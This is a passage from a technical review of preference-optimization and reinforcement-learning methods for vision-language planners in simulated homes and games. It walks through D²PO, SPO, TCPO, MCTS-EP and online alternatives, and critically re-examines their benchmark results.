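Wang and colleagues, whose simulated home supplied the chilled-apple task, built VoTa-Bench to test such planners. The agent starts with an instruction and a first-person image, and replans after seeing the result of each action. The attempt ends when the agent writes "done" or reaches 25 steps. An expert needs about 18 steps for a typical heating task, so the agent has only six or seven to spare.

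Most of the eight actions depend on earlier ones. The agent can pick something up only if it is close enough and its hand is empty. It can slice a tomato only while holding a knife, and must put the knife down before carrying a slice away. "Put down" leaves the object at the last place the agent visited, so in attempt A, "find table" determines where the apple ends up.

The example prompt that Wang and colleagues print contains only the current image and a written list of past actions, each with its result, so the model doesn't see its earlier views again.

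VoTa-Bench extends LoTa-Bench, an earlier text-only test in which the model picked the most probable action from a list of valid actions. In VoTa-Bench the model writes the action and object, so it can name an object that isn't there. Models from 2024 that were not trained for the task did poorly. In rooms laid out like those in the training data (*seen* scenes), GPT-4o completed 14.4 per cent of 549 tasks, and 23.5 per cent with five worked examples in its prompt. Qwen2-VL 7B, an open model, completed 5.8 per cent.

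### Finding pairs by tree search

Wang and colleagues' method, D²PO (dual preference optimization), needs no expert demonstrations. At each step, Qwen2-VL 7B proposes five actions, with a reason for each, and the simulator runs them. GPT-4o uses the result and the new view to grade each action from 1 to 5 for progress towards the goal. The simulator gives a second score, 5 if the action worked and 0 if it failed. The search continues from every action whose two scores average at least 3.75.

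Suppose the agent is holding the apple in front of a closed fridge. With invented grades, the search might score its proposals like this:

| Proposed action | GPT-4o's grade | Simulator's score | Average | Explored further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open fridge | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | yes |
| find table | 3 | 5 | 4.0 | yes |
| find fridge | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | no |
| put down apple | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | no |
| close fridge | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | no |

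With this threshold, the equal mix amounts to two separate tests. An action that fails can't average more than 2.5, and one that works needs a grade of at least 3. (The paper puts the cut-off at 2, but a grade of 2 averages only 3.5.)

The search explores the tree level by level. When a branch reaches the goal, the method traces it back and marks each action on it as preferred over the other actions proposed at the same point. GPT-4o selects the branches to explore, and the simulator determines whether they succeed. The paper describes no check on whether a rejected action could also have led to success, so a reasonable alternative can be marked as rejected, as in Agentic-DPO.

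In one example, the agent must put a cooked apple in the fridge and has just carried it to the microwave. The preferred response uses the microwave, and the rejected one goes to the fridge. Going to the fridge is possible and will be necessary later, but the apple has to be cooked first.

### Choosing an action and predicting its result

D²PO trains one model on two kinds of preference pairs. The first loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{action}}$, is ordinary DPO on single steps, where each output consists of the model's written reasoning and its action.

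For the second loss, the model gets the current image $o$ and an action $a$, and has to describe in words what the home will look like afterwards. The preferred description $s^w$ is what that action leads to, and the rejected description $s^l$ is what another proposed action would have led to:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{state}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s^w \mid o, a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s^w \mid o, a)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s^l \mid o, a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s^l \mid o, a)} \right)$$

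The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{action}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{state}}$, with $\lambda = 1$. The preferred and rejected outputs in each pair have the same input, so the partition functions cancel.

A *world model* predicts the results of actions. Some earlier planners run one before each action, which takes extra computation. D²PO uses prediction only in training, and the finished planner chooses its actions directly. Any benefit from learning to predict must therefore come through the parameters that prediction and action selection share.

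GPT-4o wrote the descriptions from images and the simulator's internal records, such as which objects are visible and where they are. GPT-4o's style differs from the trained model's, so the trained model first describes the current state in its own words and then predicts the next one. For the action "open microwave", one preferred description says the microwave is open with a blue plate inside and the apple is still in the agent's hand. The rejected description is of a fridge with a temperature display. A model can reject it without knowing anything about microwaves, because it doesn't mention the microwave named in the action. Pairs that contrast two possible results of the same action would be a harder test, but the method doesn't build them.

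### Results on VoTa-Bench

Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on 4,500 steps from successful branches, then trained it on about 15,000 preference pairs. The plain DPO version used only the action pairs. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed with images as input. *Unseen* scenes have room layouts that were not in the training data.

| Model | Scenes | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO on actions | D²PO |
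|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | seen | 44.6 | 53.9 | 58.1 |
| | unseen | 50.8 | 57.6 | 61.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | seen | 41.4 | 49.5 | 54.8 |
| | unseen | 48.1 | 58.8 | 61.6 |
| Llama-3.2 11B | seen | 43.0 | 46.1 | 51.2 |
| | unseen | 50.3 | 52.3 | 57.6 |

Adding state prediction to plain DPO gave a gain of between 3 and 5 points in every row. For Qwen in seen scenes, the gain was 23 more tasks out of 549. The paper's figure of 9.84 per cent for seen scenes is a relative increase. The paper does not report how much results varied between training runs, but six gains out of six are unlikely to be chance.

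It is less clear that learning to predict states from preferences caused the improvement. D²PO had everything that plain DPO had, plus thousands of descriptions written with access to the simulator's records. Ordinary supervised training on the same descriptions might have helped as much, but the experiments didn't test this.

All three models did better in unseen scenes than in seen ones. The unseen test's larger share of easy tasks doesn't explain the difference. With the seen test's mix of tasks, Qwen's unseen score with D²PO would still be about 61 per cent. The results show that the planner had not merely memorised layouts, but the new rooms were evidently no harder, so they don't show how it would cope with a more difficult home.

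Wang and colleagues also report that D²PO plans more efficiently. Their measure multiplies success by $L^*/\max(L^*, \hat L)$, where $L^*$ is the length of the expert's attempt and $\hat L$ the length of the model's, so a success that takes twice as long as the expert's counts half. Qwen's score in seen scenes rose from 49.4 with DPO to 53.3 with D²PO. Dividing each score by the corresponding success rate gives 0.92 in both cases, so Qwen's successful attempts were no more direct with D²PO than with DPO. For the other two models, this ratio rose by 0.01 or 0.02. Nearly all of the reported improvement in efficiency therefore comes from the higher success rate.

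### Length matters less than the kind of task

Here are Qwen's results in seen scenes by type of task, in per cent, in order of the average number of steps in the test's reference plans:

| Task | Steps | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO on actions | D²PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examine an object under a lamp | 4.0 | 70.8 | 72.2 | 84.7 |
| Pick up and place | 4.5 | 69.0 | 81.0 | 84.5 |
| Stack and place | 10.6 | 6.3 | 10.4 | 12.5 |
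| Clean and place | 12.7 | 26.8 | 44.6 | 48.2 |
| Cool and place | 15.5 | 31.7 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Heat and place | 18.4 | 58.9 | 60.7 | 66.4 |

The shortest tasks are the easiest, but among the rest, length doesn't predict difficulty well. Heating takes the most steps, yet Qwen did better at it than at cleaning, cooling or stacking. One likely reason is that heating follows a fixed routine with the microwave, which the agent can learn as a whole.

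Stacking tasks remained very hard. For example, the agent might have to put a sponge in a pot and then carry both to the sink. It solved 3 of the 48 tasks after supervised training, 5 after DPO and 6 after D²PO. Wang and colleagues balanced their training data across task types, so a shortage of stacking examples probably doesn't fully explain the low scores.

Plain DPO sometimes performed worse than supervised training. On heating tasks, it lowered LLaVA's success rate from 50.5 to 44.9 per cent and Llama's from 46.7 to 43.9 per cent. Adding state prediction raised both above their supervised levels, to 60.7 and 48.6 per cent.

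Wang and colleagues varied the training set from 2,000 supervised steps and 6,000 preference pairs to 15,000 steps and 50,000 pairs. D²PO's performance improved at first, then levelled off or declined slightly as the data grew. They suspect overfitting, because the supervised steps and the pairs come from the same searches. ETO's repeated rounds similarly reused the same tasks and expert attempts. Larger models did help, and D²PO's relative improvement over supervised training was still about 30 per cent with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen.

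In another version, the model predicted the next state from the goal and the history, without the action. It did worse than the standard version in seen scenes and better in unseen ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that removing the action lets the model predict possible outcomes more freely. But the model must then infer a good action before it can predict a good next state, so this version may just give it more training in planning.

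### Which mistakes DPO repairs

Wang and colleagues used the language model DeepSeek-R1 to see what had changed. It compared Qwen's faulty attempts in seen scenes with standard attempts and classified the mistakes. One attempt can contain several kinds of mistake. A *dependency error* is an action taken before its preconditions hold, such as putting down an apple the agent isn't holding. An *affordance error* is an attempt to use an object in a way it doesn't allow, or to use an object that doesn't exist. The last row of the table can be calculated from the success rates.

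| | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO on actions | D²PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency errors | 212 | 157 | 141 |
| Affordance errors | 144 | 141 | 128 |
| Wasted steps | 141 | 93 | 78 |
| Other | 20 | 16 | 17 |
| Failed attempts | 304 | 253 | 230 |

DPO on actions cut dependency errors by 26 per cent and wasted steps by 34 per cent, but affordance errors by only 2 per cent. One plausible explanation is that the model can learn the order of actions from pairs like the cooked apple example, where the rejected action was possible but came too early. A rule such as "pick it up before you put it down" applies to every object, but the model has to learn which actions are possible for each object separately. Another plausible explanation is that some affordance errors involve objects that aren't there, and a model that neglects the image can't avoid those by learning better habits in text. No experiment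 has tested these explanations separately.

In the table, dependency errors fell by 10 per cent from DPO to D²PO, affordance errors by 9 per cent, failed attempts by 9 per cent and wasted steps by 16 per cent. State prediction seems to have made the planner somewhat better all round. There is little sign that it helped most with dependencies, as it ought to, since it teaches what each action changes. Plain DPO accounts for 55 of the 71 dependency errors that disappeared between supervised training and D²PO.

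### A planner that judges its own reasoning

D²PO's search needs GPT-4o and a simulator. *Structured Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Long-Horizon Task Planning* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses neither to label preference pairs. In its method, SPO, Qwen2.5-VL 7B writes five chains of reasoning for the same situation, each ending in an action. The same model then scores each chain on whether it fits the task and the history, whether it uses the image, and how good it is overall.

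The chain with the highest overall score becomes the preferred one. If several tie, SPO takes the one whose action appears most often among the five. The rejected chain can be of three kinds:

- a chain that scores almost as well but ends in a different action;
- a poor chain that ends in a different action;
- a poor chain that ends in the same action.

The last kind is meant to teach better reasoning even when the action doesn't change. Training uses the ordinary DPO loss in four stages, from the shortest tasks to the longest, and mixes in some earlier tasks at each stage.

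Nothing in this process checks whether an action works. If four of the five chains leave out the step of picking up the apple and all score equally well, the majority's mistake becomes the preferred answer. The same model also both plans and judges. Liang and colleagues show a case in which it mistakes a wrench for a spoon, and it is unlikely to notice this error when it grades the chain for its use of the image.

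They tested SPO on their own benchmark, ExtendaBench, which has 1,509 tasks in two home simulators, VirtualHome and Habitat 2.0. GPT-4o generated most of the material, and the researchers ran the plans in the simulators. The benchmark sorts tasks by the number of actions they require. The planner gets only images and written instructions. The table shows success rates in per cent. *Step by step* means the untrained model with a prompt to reason before acting.

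| Actions required | VirtualHome, untrained | VirtualHome, step by step | VirtualHome, SPO | Habitat, untrained | Habitat, step by step | Habitat, SPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 35.0 | 41.7 | 48.3 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 10 to 20 | 9.6 | 3.9 | 13.5 | 8.6 | 8.6 | 11.4 |
| 20 to 30 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Over 30 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 12.0 | 11.8 | 16.8 | 10.5 | 14.6 | 15.4 |

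SPO's gains are almost all on short tasks. The VirtualHome percentages correspond to eight more successes among the shortest tasks, two more in the next group, no more in the third and one more among the 46 longest. In Habitat, SPO solved one more task than the step-by-step prompt, which needs no training. These results don't support the claim that SPO is particularly good at long tasks, although it met slightly more of the individual goals in the longest VirtualHome tasks, 31.4 per cent against 27.5 for the untrained model.

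Some decline with length is inevitable, because one uncorrected mistake makes the whole attempt fail. The planner solved 48.3 per cent of the shortest VirtualHome tasks, which average 7.5 actions. That is the success rate expected if each action had a 90.7 per cent chance of being right. At the same accuracy per action, the planner would solve about 28 per cent of the next group (13 actions on average) and 11 per cent of the third (22 actions), but it solved only 13.5 and 3.3 per cent. Longer tasks must therefore be harder at each step as well. Their instructions are more than three times as long, and the planner has to keep track of which parts it has finished. In one example, the untrained model goes back to the stove to bake a salmon that it has already baked. A VoTa-Bench heating task is also long, but it has only one object to track.

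SPO's gain over plain DPO depends on which version of DPO it is compared with. Self-Rewarding, an earlier method that also has the model judge itself, applies DPO to the best and worst answers as ranked by a single score. After three rounds in VirtualHome, its success rate matched the untrained model's at every length, and SPO's was 4.8 points higher on average. Liang and colleagues also ran DPO with only one of their three kinds of rejected chain. The best of these versions reached 15.3 per cent, and combining all three kinds added 1.5 points, or about three tasks.

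Using GPT-4o as a better judge to score the chains raised average success in VirtualHome from 16.8 to 19.3 per cent. Training in stages also helped. When chains were scored for both text and image, the staged curriculum raised success from 13.6 to 16.8 per cent. Without the curriculum, scoring for text alone gave 13.7 per cent, so adding the image score did not raise the success rate, but it did raise the share of goals met from 41.1 to 44.1 per cent.

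### Preferences over thoughts

As Kong and colleagues found with image-reading models, DPO on a whole response doesn't necessarily improve the reasoning in it. Jiao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *TCPO*, want training to change the reasoning itself. They argue that training the action directly can break its connection with the thought before it, so that a model reasons sensibly and then writes an action that isn't allowed. For a thought $z$ and an action $a$ that follow a history $h$, TCPO replaces the implicit reward with

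$$\beta\, p(a \mid z)\, \log \frac{\pi_\theta(z \mid h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z, a \mid h)}$$

The trained policy's probability inside the logarithm now covers only the thought. The factor $p(a \mid z)$ is the probability that the thought leads to the action, so a thought that makes the action only 50% likely has its score halved. A second term in the loss, weighted by $\kappa = 0.1$, penalises changes in $p(a \mid z)$ from the reference policy, so that the model keeps turning thoughts into actions as it did before. RC-DPO instead uses a loss that trains the answer to depend on a good chain.

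TCPO labels preference pairs using a score from the environment. An attempt earns 50 points for success and loses a point for illegal actions. TCPO passes this score back to individual steps with a discount, so later steps get more of it. Jiao and colleagues build pairs from attempts at the same type of task, so the two steps in a pair can have different histories. The derivation drops the partition function, but that term cancels only when both steps start from the same state. A step can also end up preferred because its attempt had an easier room or a luckier search.

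In the TCPO paper, LLaVA-1.6 7B was trained on 45,000 examples from GPT-4 and then on its own attempts in the visual version of ALFWorld. The average success rate was 26.7 per cent with TCPO and 18.8 per cent with plain DPO. The paper reports TCPO results by task type but not by task length. Success was 41.7 per cent for placing one object and 27.3 per cent for placing two. It was 28.6 per cent for heating but 5.9 per cent for cooling, although the two routines are similar in ALFWorld.

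There are several reasons to treat the 8-point gain with caution. Besides the image, the planner's prompt includes a text description that names every object in an open cabinet, and a list of all the actions allowed at that moment, so the test is weak evidence of planning from vision. Jiao and colleagues measured success on the tasks that came up during training, with no separate test set, and chose $\kappa$ by its results in the same environment. Average success was 13.3 per cent at $\kappa = 0.001$ but 23.0 per cent with the term removed. A weight so close to zero should make almost no difference, so the results probably vary a good deal from run to run.

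### Repeated search and training

D²PO searches once, with an untrained model, while Xu and colleagues' MCTS-EP repeats the search as the planner improves. The planner first learns to imitate a small set of expert attempts. In each round, it guides a Monte Carlo tree search, fine-tunes on the successful attempts the search finds, and then trains with DPO on pairs of actions from the same state.

At each state $s$, the search follows the action with the highest value of

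$$Q(s,a) + c\, \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \sqrt{\frac{N(s)}{1 + N(s,a)}}$$

Here $Q$ is the action's average result so far, $N$ is the number of visits, and $c$ sets how much the search explores. As in Agent Q, rarely tried actions get a bonus. The bonus is larger for actions the planner considers likely. A separate critic model decides whether a new branch is worth extending. The planner then continues to the end of the attempt, which scores 1 for success, 0.5 for partial success and 0 for failure. The preferred action in each pair is the one with the higher average. No person or outside model labels the pairs, but the averages are rough because the search uses only three simulations, with up to three actions at each point.

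To save memory, the visual planner keeps only the latest image. At each step it describes the current image in text, and it uses these descriptions in place of earlier images. If it fails to detect an apple on the counter, its description will omit the apple too.

Xu and colleagues tested models on the text and image versions of ALFWorld. Llama-3.1 8B completed 92 per cent of the text tasks. Qwen2-VL 7B completed 87 per cent of the image tasks with only one attempt at each, compared with 82 per cent for EMMA. These scores are not comparable with those on VoTa-Bench, because cooling an apple takes one command in ALFWorld but many separate actions in VoTa-Bench. The third test, WebShop, used only text.

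The paper has no version trained with DPO alone, but it does show what each stage of training adds:

| Training | Visual ALFWorld, success (%) | Visual ALFWorld, steps | WebShop, average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert attempts only | 53 | – | 0.61 |
| with successes found by search | 87 | 11.8 | 0.68 |
| with DPO as well | 87 | 9.9 | 0.81 |

In the visual household environment, all the improvement in success came from imitating attempts that the search found. DPO only made the attempts shorter, by about two steps. On WebShop, DPO improved performance more than fine-tuning did. One possible reason is that ALFWorld's reward depends on finishing the task, which imitation can teach, while WebShop's reward also depends on choosing well among similar products.

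MCTS-EP's reported average of 9.9 steps, compared with 19.5 for EMMA, probably overstates the saving. The averages for older agents appear to include failed attempts, since one agent that almost never succeeded averaged 29.5 steps, close to an apparent limit of 30. The averages for MCTS-EP appear to exclude failures, since a version that succeeded in only 17 per cent of two-object tasks averaged 9 steps on those tasks. If failures count as 30 steps for both agents, MCTS-EP averages about 12.5, still well below EMMA.

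Xu and colleagues also give a proof that a policy guided by search does at least as well as the policy it starts from. The proof treats the search as a mixture of two policies, but it defines one of them as the planner's probabilities minus 1. Those numbers are never positive, so they can't be a policy. The evidence for the method is therefore experimental.

Tasks that involve finding and placing two objects were the hardest for this planner too. It succeeded in half of these visual tasks, both with and without DPO. EMMA, which made repeated attempts, succeeded in 67 per cent.

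## Fixed comparisons against learning from live interaction

Long tasks and tasks with several objects remained hard for planners trained on preference pairs. The cause might be the DPO loss, or it might be training on attempts collected beforehand. These are separate choices, because developers can also apply the DPO loss to pairs that the model has just produced.

### Coverage

Training data have good *coverage* if they contain the situations that the trained agent will reach. Suppose developers record attempt A, the twelve-step plan for chilling an apple, and build one preference pair at each step, with the expert's action preferred to a wrong one. After training, two policies each choose the expert's action 97 per cent of the time at every step and give the same probability to each rejected action. Both rank all twelve pairs correctly and have the same DPO loss.

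Suppose each policy makes its first mistake, such as closing the fridge with the apple still in its hand. No recorded pair starts from that state. One policy repeatedly tries to put the apple down, which fails while the door is shut, whereas the other opens the door and carries on. If the first policy never recovers from a mistake, it completes $0.97^{12}$, or 69 per cent, of its attempts. If the second recovers four times out of five, it completes about 93 per cent.

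Adding more pairs along the same route wouldn't distinguish these policies. Pairs of whole attempts cover a few more situations, because a failed attempt includes states that follow a mistake. But the loss only makes the actions taken in those states less likely, and provides no example of what the agent should have done instead.

### How much the data must cover

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, measure coverage with a ratio. If the recorded answers come from the reference policy, they cover another policy $\pi$ well when

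$$\max_{x,y}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

for a moderate $C$. *Global* coverage requires this of every possible policy, and *local* coverage only of policies within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy. Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee a good result. Online reinforcement learning needs only local coverage, even when its reward model learned from the same recorded pairs.

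Their proof uses three answers, two of which are in the data. Suppose the reference policy gives the two recorded answers a probability of 0.5 each and the third answer zero, and the recorded answers are equally good. The best policy is then the reference policy itself. But a policy that gives the recorded answers 0.18 each and the third 0.63 has the same margin between the recorded answers, so it has the same DPO loss. At $\beta = 0.1$, its implicit rewards for the recorded answers are wrong by only 0.1, yet its KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite. This is an extreme case of likelihood displacement. A real language model gives every answer some probability, so the divergence would be large instead of infinite.

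Online reinforcement learning samples from the current policy, so it would soon draw the third answer, and the KL penalty applies to whatever it draws. If the reward model's scores stay between $-R$ and $R$, the KL divergence of the resulting policy can't exceed $2R/\beta$.

Shifting probability away from the recorded answers can also help. Song and colleagues give an example in which the best answer is missing from the data, but the model generalises well enough that DPO makes that answer more likely and both recorded answers less likely.

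The proofs treat each answer as a single choice. For an agent, global coverage is even harder to achieve, because the probability of a whole attempt is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If the reference policy gives the right action a probability of 0.1 at each of twelve steps, it produces the whole sequence once in a trillion attempts. For a policy that always takes the right actions, the ratio above is a trillion.

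### What the loss contributes

In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) keep the data fixed and vary the loss. They bound how far the learned policy can be from the best one. The bound gets worse when the data has poor coverage or when the loss curve is flat. Where the curve is flat, two very different policies can have almost the same loss. DPO's logistic loss flattens exponentially as the margin grows, whereas IPO's squared loss has the same curvature everywhere.

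They tested this by training a 770-million-parameter T5 model to summarise Reddit posts. With DPO's logistic loss, the summaries improved for about 2,000 steps and then became much worse, as judged by Gemini 1.0 Ultra. With IPO's squared loss, they improved about as fast and stayed good. By the end, the gap between the two log-ratios in a pair averaged 73 under DPO and about 5 under IPO. At $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 73 corresponds to a 99.9 per cent probability that people would choose the preferred summary, although human judges often disagree about summaries.

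The DPO loss itself has a weakness on fixed data. IPO's squared loss doesn't reliably fix it, since IPO has had mixed results against DPO in other tests. No loss can supply states that are missing from the data.

The bound requires the data to cover only the best policy, a weaker condition than global coverage. To use this weaker condition, Agarwal and colleagues assume that log-probabilities stay within a fixed range, but their experiment shows how far DPO can widen that range.

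### Fresh pairs with the same loss

The smallest change is to keep the DPO loss and have the updated model produce new pairs, as ETO and MCTS-EP do over a few rounds. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can work without a special search for new behaviour. Each round moves the policy closer to the best one, so its next samples include more of the answers the best policy would give. To reduce the error to $\epsilon$, the number of pairs needed from the starting policy is proportional to $C/\epsilon^2$ in the worst case, while the number of fresh pairs needed is proportional to only $C \log(1/\epsilon)$. Cutting the error from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore takes 100 times as many pairs from the starting policy, but only twice as many fresh ones.

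The result applies to single choices with labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model. It also requires each batch to exceed a minimum size that depends on how well the starting policy covers the best policy, so a model that almost never does the right thing needs a very large batch. This may be why ETO failed on WebShop when Llama-2 was trained on pairs of its own poor attempts, without the expert demonstrations.

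Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested the effect of stale data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own answers and updated the copy of the model that wrote those answers either never (offline DPO), every few steps or at every step. A program checked the mathematics answers, and a reward model scored the chat answers. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 and the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4o as the judge, both in per cent.

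| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 |
| DPO, updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 |
| DPO, updated every step | 58.7 | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 |

When trained on fresh answers, DPO and GRPO performed almost equally well, so the choice of loss mattered little. Stale answers reduced the gains substantially, with offline DPO achieving over half of online DPO's improvement in mathematics but only about a quarter of it in chat. The chat scores may partly reflect the reward model's bias toward long answers, since answers grew longer during training, though the win rate corrects for length.

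On mathematics, the data didn't have to be perfectly fresh. Updating every 100 steps gave 58.9 per cent, as good as updating at every step. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest this would suit agents, because the model can keep learning while slow attempts finish. In chat, however, updating every 100 steps made training too unstable.

Neither task involves an environment, so these results concern answers missing from the data, not states the agent had never visited. Feng, Tang and colleagues (2026) study a setting closer to an agent's in *EmbodiedWorld-200K*. Their model, Qwen3-VL-4B, sees one image from a video game and an instruction such as "Head to the line of trees", and writes out a sequence of moves and turns. They first fine-tuned it on recordings drawn from a collection of about 150 games, then adapted it to GTA5, which was not in that collection.

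The second stage ran the model's proposed moves in a *video world model*, which predicts what the camera would see after each move. Another model judged from the predicted frames whether the moves had fulfilled the instruction. Those judgements provided the preferred and rejected sequences for DPO.

On recorded GTA5 clips, the score for matching the recorded path rose from 66.1 to 92.7 out of 100, and the average error in the final position fell from 48.9 to 13.4 units of movement. Directional accuracy fell slightly, from 84.4 to 82.8 per cent. This suggests the model mainly learned how far each move would carry it in the new game, which Feng and colleagues mention as an example of what this stage should teach. They report no PPO or GRPO run for comparison. The model plans its whole route from the first image, so the test can't measure whether it recovers from mistakes.

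### Online reinforcement learning with a task reward

A second remedy is to drop the preference pairs and let the agent learn from the outcomes of its own attempts. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, analyse what this adds by treating planning as finding a route through a network in which each point is a situation and each link is a valid action.

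Supervised training teaches a model to make each choice as often as it appears in the data. If 3 in 10 recorded routes to a target turn left at a given point, the trained model turns left there 30 per cent of the time. If no recorded route to that target passes through the point, every choice there has the same loss, which is the coverage problem again.

They then study the policy gradient, the principle behind PPO and GRPO. With a reward of 1 for a correct route, 0 for a wrong one and no KL penalty, each update is identical to supervised training on the correct routes the model has just found. The advantage over ordinary supervised training comes from exploration, which keeps adding correct routes that the original data lacked. MCTS-EP's results in visual ALFWorld fit this account, since imitating the successes found by search produced all of its gain in success rate. GRPO in its usual form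 also learns from failures, so the equivalence doesn't fully describe it.

Policy gradient training has a drawback too. The model settles on fewer and fewer routes, even after it solves every training task. A KL penalty slows this but can reduce accuracy. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, preserves the variety of routes and can reuse old data, but it needs rewards for individual steps to avoid biased estimates. Wang and colleagues, who did not study DPO, confirmed these predictions with a one-layer transformer on a network of 100 points and on a block-stacking puzzle.

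### ALFWorld revisited

In ETO's 2024 experiments, PPO solved fewer than 30 per cent of ALFWorld tasks with Llama-2-7B. Later papers report much higher success rates. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025), which introduced GiGPO, reports 54.4 per cent for PPO and 72.8 per cent for GRPO in one set of runs, and 77.6 per cent for GRPO in a second set. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) lists the same GRPO figures and gives 80.4 per cent for PPO in the second set.

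These scores show that PPO can learn from ALFWorld's all-or-nothing reward, but the later runs used newer Qwen2.5 models, so we can't tell whether PPO would have beaten ETO in 2024.

The closest thing to a comparison between preference pairs and online training combines results from two papers that both used Qwen2.5-1.5B. The ETO and HPL scores come from Gao and colleagues and are for unseen tasks. The other scores come from *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which proposes ProGPO.

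| Method | Kind of training | ALFWorld success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ETO | pairs of whole attempts | 66.4 |
| HPL | pairs of attempts and action groups | 74.1 |
| GRPO | online | 75.8 |
| GiGPO | online, with credit for steps | 85.5 |
| HGPO | online, later variant of GiGPO | 87.8 |
| ProGPO | online, later variant of GiGPO | 90.1 |

Plain GRPO barely outperforms the best method based on pairs. Online methods that also assign credit to individual steps outperform it by a wide margin. The comparison isn't fair, because Gao and colleagues allowed 30 actions per attempt, while online studies in this line of work typically allow 50. A fair test would use the same model, expert data, step limit and number of attempts for both kinds of training.

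The number of attempts differs widely between methods. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization* uses 128 attempts per update, eight at each of 16 tasks, and makes 250 updates, for a total of 32,000. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026), which introduced HGPO, also runs 128 environments at once. ETO needed about 3,300 attempts for the one round that helped it on ALFWorld.

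But finer preference pairs also take a lot of computation to build. HPL needs nearly a million model calls to build its pairs, while 32,000 live attempts of at most 50 actions each need at most 1.6 million. Offline pairs therefore save a lot of computation only with simple methods, such as ETO and Agentic-DPO. Agentic-DPO roughly matched GRPO on τ-bench and took about an eighth of the time per training step.

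### PPO against DPO on a robot arm

*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO, DPO and GRPO directly on one embodied task. In a simulator, OpenVLA, the model that GRAPE had trained with DPO, had to pick up an object and place it in or on another. PPO did best, while DPO and GRPO struggled to learn anything useful.

GRPO also learns from fresh attempts but still failed, so fresh data alone did not solve the problem. PPO relies on a learned value estimate instead of comparing attempts. Liu and colleagues suspect that GRPO's comparisons become unreliable when every action changes what the robot faces next. They attribute DPO's result to sparse rewards, which make attempts hard to rank, and to the difference between the recorded data and the situations the robot meets when acting.

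The test put DPO at a disadvantage. Liu and colleagues ranked attempts only by the stages completed, without GRAPE's richer scoring, although careful selection of pairs mattered in GRAPE's own experiments. They also didn't try DPO with fresh pairs, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the loss from that of old data. Each algorithm had only two training runs, and a chart shows the results without exact success rates.

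PPO took about 42 hours on one A100 graphics processor. Liu and colleagues reduced memory use from 81 to 44 gigabytes by having the policy and the value estimate share one network. They also fine-tuned OpenVLA on 140 demonstrations first, which halved the number of simulator steps PPO needed, though PPO eventually reached similar performance without the demonstrations.

They then compared PPO with supervised training under conditions that differed from the training data. PPO's advantage was largest when the robot or the objects started in new positions, or when the object moved partway through an attempt. It was moderate for new objects and instructions, and absent for new tables and textures. Ordinary demonstrations don't include an object that moves during an attempt, so practice should help most in that case.

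### Mixtures

A third remedy combines recorded data with live attempts. Song and colleagues propose HyPO, which applies the DPO loss to recorded pairs and a KL penalty to fresh samples from the current policy. These samples don't have to be labelled, so the method needs no reward model. On Reddit summaries, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with HyPO had a win rate of 50.5 per cent, compared with 44.4 for DPO, and a KL divergence from the reference policy of 49, compared with 69. It still fell short of published PPO results. For an agent, the unlabelled samples would discourage strange behaviour, but they wouldn't show whether an attempt to recover had worked.

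More often, developers begin with supervised training and continue with reinforcement learning. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *EmbRACE-3K* with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using photorealistic simulated scenes, indoors and outdoors. They trained the model first on 2,344 human demonstrations with written reasoning, then with GRPO. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Task | Familiar scenes, supervised | Familiar scenes, with GRPO | New scenes, supervised | New scenes, with GRPO |
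|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a visible target | 72.9 | 81.4 | 49.1 | 53.2 |
| Search for a hidden target | 71.4 | 60.7 | 22.8 | 30.9 |
| Follow spatial descriptions | 68.6 | 68.6 | 35.6 | 42.4 |
| Reach several goals in order | 81.8 | 81.8 | 18.9 | 27.0 |
| Open a door | 80.2 | 73.6 | 42.4 | 45.5 |
| Pick up and drop an object | 44.1 | 50.0 | 32.8 | 37.5 |

GRPO helped with all six kinds of task in new scenes, but the results in familiar scenes were mixed. The numbers of tasks are small, so the fall from 71.4 to 60.7 per cent is a difference of three searches out of 28, and the rise from 18.9 to 27.0 per cent is a difference of three tasks out of 37. The reward checked the format and content of the model's actions, so the model may not have practised whole attempts. Lin and colleagues did not train a DPO version.

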